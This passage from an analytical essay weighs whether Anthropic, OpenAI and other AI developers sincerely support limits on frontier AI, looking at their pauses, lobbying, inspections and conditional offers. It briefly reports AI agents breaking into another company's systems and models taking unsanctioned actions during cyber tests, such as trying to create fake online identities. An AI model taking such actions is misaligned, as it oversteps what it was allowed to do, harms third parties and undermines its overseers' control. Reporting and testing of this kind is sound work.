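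OpenAI's two reasons were its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and early evidence that Astra might have hacking abilities the company classes as critical. The company wrote that tighter security had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring also added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

The pause counts in OpenAI's favour. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused without requiring anyone else to stop, only days after Anthropic said it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. The pause also weakens the claim that no developer can slow down alone, at least for slowdowns of a few weeks.

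But an insincere company might have paused too. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Several of its safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Suppose 90 percent of sincere companies and 60 percent of insincere ones would pause in that position. Someone who had put the chance that OpenAI was sincere at 50 percent should then raise it to only 60 percent after the pause.

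How much OpenAI sacrificed is also uncertain. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack, but that figure excludes lost research time, which may have been worth far more. On August 28, ten days after announcing the pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, Fortune (2026) reports. It released Astra in early September. It is unclear whether the new training run was the one OpenAI had put on hold. If it was, the hold lasted only weeks.

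A short pause can still be substantive. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that is. On this view, OpenAI was right to resume if it had met the standard. But OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework at the time, so outsiders had no fixed standard to check the decision against.

### Anthropic's sacrifices

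Amodei gave a longer list for Anthropic in October, when he answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI by naming nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few organisations helping it with cyber defence. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

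In November, Anthropic delayed its next model and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, to alignment, security and safeguards work.

Some of these measures are more relevant to a speed limit than others. Withholding a model costs a company sales, but its own researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. The training delay and the staff moves are better evidence because they take time and talent away from the race. However, Anthropic can reverse both, and the estimate of what it has given up comes from Amodei himself.

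### A costlier offer

On June 10, Jeremy Howard challenged the leading lab to make a much larger sacrifice (Howard, 2026). The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Anthropic was doing the opposite with its June models.

Suppose a company's best model stays its best for five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait keeps the model out of capability research for about 9 percent of that time. The legal wait Amodei wants would keep it out for 40 to 60 percent, and Howard's rule would keep it out the whole time. Anthropic's wait also gives rivals no extra access.

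Hardly any insincere company would accept Howard's terms, so accepting them would remove most doubts about a company's motives. But a sincere company might also refuse, because it could expect less careful rivals to overtake it using its own model. The offer resembles the $5 billion measure in the earlier example, which neither kind of company adopts.

Howard's rule would probably not slow AI development either, because a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. The frontier would then advance with a different company in the lead. Howard, who opposes a slowdown himself, argued instead that under the rule the frontier would by definition not advance.

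Other critics want Anthropic to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. A 14-day wait for each would delay that point by 84 days. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

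On the same assumptions, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days of delay. Most of the possible delay therefore comes from the part that Anthropic will accept only as a rule that also applies to other developers. An insincere company might make the same offer if it expected no such law to pass.

### Inspection, and asking while ahead

Companies that cut corners have more to fear from inspectors, so a company's willingness to let them in is some evidence that it isn't cutting corners. Anthropic, for example, has evaluators working inside the company. Inspection is weaker evidence if a company picks inspectors who depend on it for money, or controls what they publish.

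It can also make an open company look worse than a closed one. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that kept such testers out would have no such record.

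The last test is whether a company asks for limits when it is ahead as well as when it is behind. A company that is behind has an obvious reason to want everyone to stop. In March 2023, for example, when Elon Musk had no frontier model of his own, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4.

OpenAI's record fits self-binding fairly well. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) notes that OpenAI has called since 2023, when it led the field, for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capability. But the request was never specific enough to threaten OpenAI's lead.

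Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2023 it promised to pause if its safeguards fell short. It dropped that promise in February 2026, the same month that, by Amodei's account, it first had the Mythos-class models that gave it a lead. This is what a company would do if it turned against a threshold once it expected to reach it first. But the timing may be a coincidence, and Anthropic gave its competitors' progress as a reason. Later that year, it asked for legal limits on speed when at least one observer thought it was winning.

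This test can fail because companies often don't know who is ahead. A leader may also ask for a general stop to preserve its lead.

### Five companies compared

The table applies all six tests to five developers. "Unknown" marks missing evidence and does not mean that the company has done nothing.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the rule constrain it now? | Yes, the proposed wait would | Depends where the limit is set | Not at first, since reviews would be voluntary | Unknown | Unknown |
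| Is the request specific? | Mostly, though which models count is unclear | Names a measure but no number or enforcer | Names an enforcer; threshold unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does lobbying match public speech? | Partly; its draft bill was weaker than its essays | Partly; it backed audits but resisted outside evaluations | Partly; Hassabis wants outside tests, Google opposed some bills | Largely, but it has asked for little | Musk backed California's SB 1047; otherwise unknown |
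| Does it accept costs first? | Yes, a training delay and a 14-day wait | Yes, a two-week pause and a run on hold | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does it allow inspection? | Yes, evaluators inside the company | Agreed to outside audits in the White House Accord | Agreed to outside audits in the accord | Agreed to outside audits in the accord | Agreed to outside audits in the accord |
| Does it ask while ahead and behind? | Partly; it dropped one promise, then asked for a law | Yes, but in general terms | Unknown | Unknown | Musk asked while behind; otherwise unknown |

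Observers have enough material to judge Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have made some real sacrifices, but their lobbying counts against them. Gaps in the evidence on the other three developers make it impossible to rank all five.

Comparing lobbying with public statements also favours companies that promise little. Meta's lobbying largely matches its statements because the company has seldom asked for limits, but this consistency does not make its models safer.

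### "Not a safe AI company"

Critics judged Anthropic more harshly in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it. The signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and say it uses its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public.

More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

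*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS, alongside the statement, accused Anthropic of weakening its safety policy in February, lobbying to weaken safety bills, and warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.

The charge about investors deserves particular attention because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, which makes it harder for Anthropic to misrepresent its plans to them than in an essay. But a sincere company caught in a race would also have to tell its investors that it was racing.

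The charge about the February policy is accurate, but the signers' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is doubtful, since its chief science officer explained the decision to TIME. The leaked draft and the changes Anthropic sought to SB 1047 lend some support to the lobbying charge, but Anthropic also backed several state bills that other developers or their trade associations opposed.

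The statement is more useful as a criticism of Anthropic's branding than as a comparison of companies. Its introduction says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. It gives no reason to think OpenAI or xAI is safer.

Signing also required little sacrifice, and some signers, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have commercial interests. Such a varied group is unlikely to share a commercial motive, but people who disagree this much cannot all want the same remedy.

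Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. It faced a similar accusation in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That addresses how carefully Anthropic builds AI, but not whether it should be racing to build it. Amodei comes closer to answering that question in his essay of November 30. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that it also gives Anthropic more power to raise other companies' standards.

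Nate Soares of MIRI, who signed the statement, proposed a different standard the next day. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he wrote that he was not sure what a company should do if it believed it could build a dangerous technology more safely than its competitors, but he was confident that it must do everything in its power to change the circumstances that force the choice. By this standard, Anthropic's weak draft bill counts against the company more than its decision to keep training models does, because the bill was a chance to change those circumstances.

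### Mixed motives and untested offers

People in the same company can have different motives, so evidence about one executive may reveal little about another. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. At OpenAI, Pachocki called for mandatory standards within weeks of the company's policy staff asking Massachusetts to drop its outside evaluations.

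Such a contradiction may reflect a disagreement between colleagues rather than a lie. A legislator needs to know which of them controls the lobbying and the training schedule. Employees who want limits but are losing the internal argument have an additional reason to ask for a law, since it would bind their managers.

Conditional offers are especially hard to judge. Anthropic's June offer required rivals to verifiably slow down too, and The Star reports that many observers thought this condition was nearly impossible to meet soon. The analyst Rob Enderle called enforcing such a pause "practically impossible", according to PYMNTS. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining a pause would cost a company $20 billion and that the condition has a 2 percent chance of being met. The offer's expected cost is then $400 million, and the company gets the goodwill immediately, so even an insincere company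 could afford to make it.

A sincere company and one that is positioning itself strategically could make the same offer in the same words, and only a rival's acceptance would show which is which. Until then, the best evidence is whether the company works to bring about the condition attached to its offer. Anthropic promised in June to do so, and observers can at least check what comes of that promise.

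A legislator may not need to determine a company's motive. If a rule is worth having, and breaking it would hurt the company more than help it, even an insincere company will obey it for the same reason it obeys other laws. Limits on CFCs helped the ozone layer whether DuPont cared about protecting it or about selling substitutes.

Motive matters more when officials have to take a company's word, for example on which safeguards are practical, or when they accept a voluntary promise in place of a law. A legislator who accepts such a promise while 86 percent sure the company is sincere still takes about a one-in-seven chance that it will abandon the promise as soon as keeping it hurts its business.
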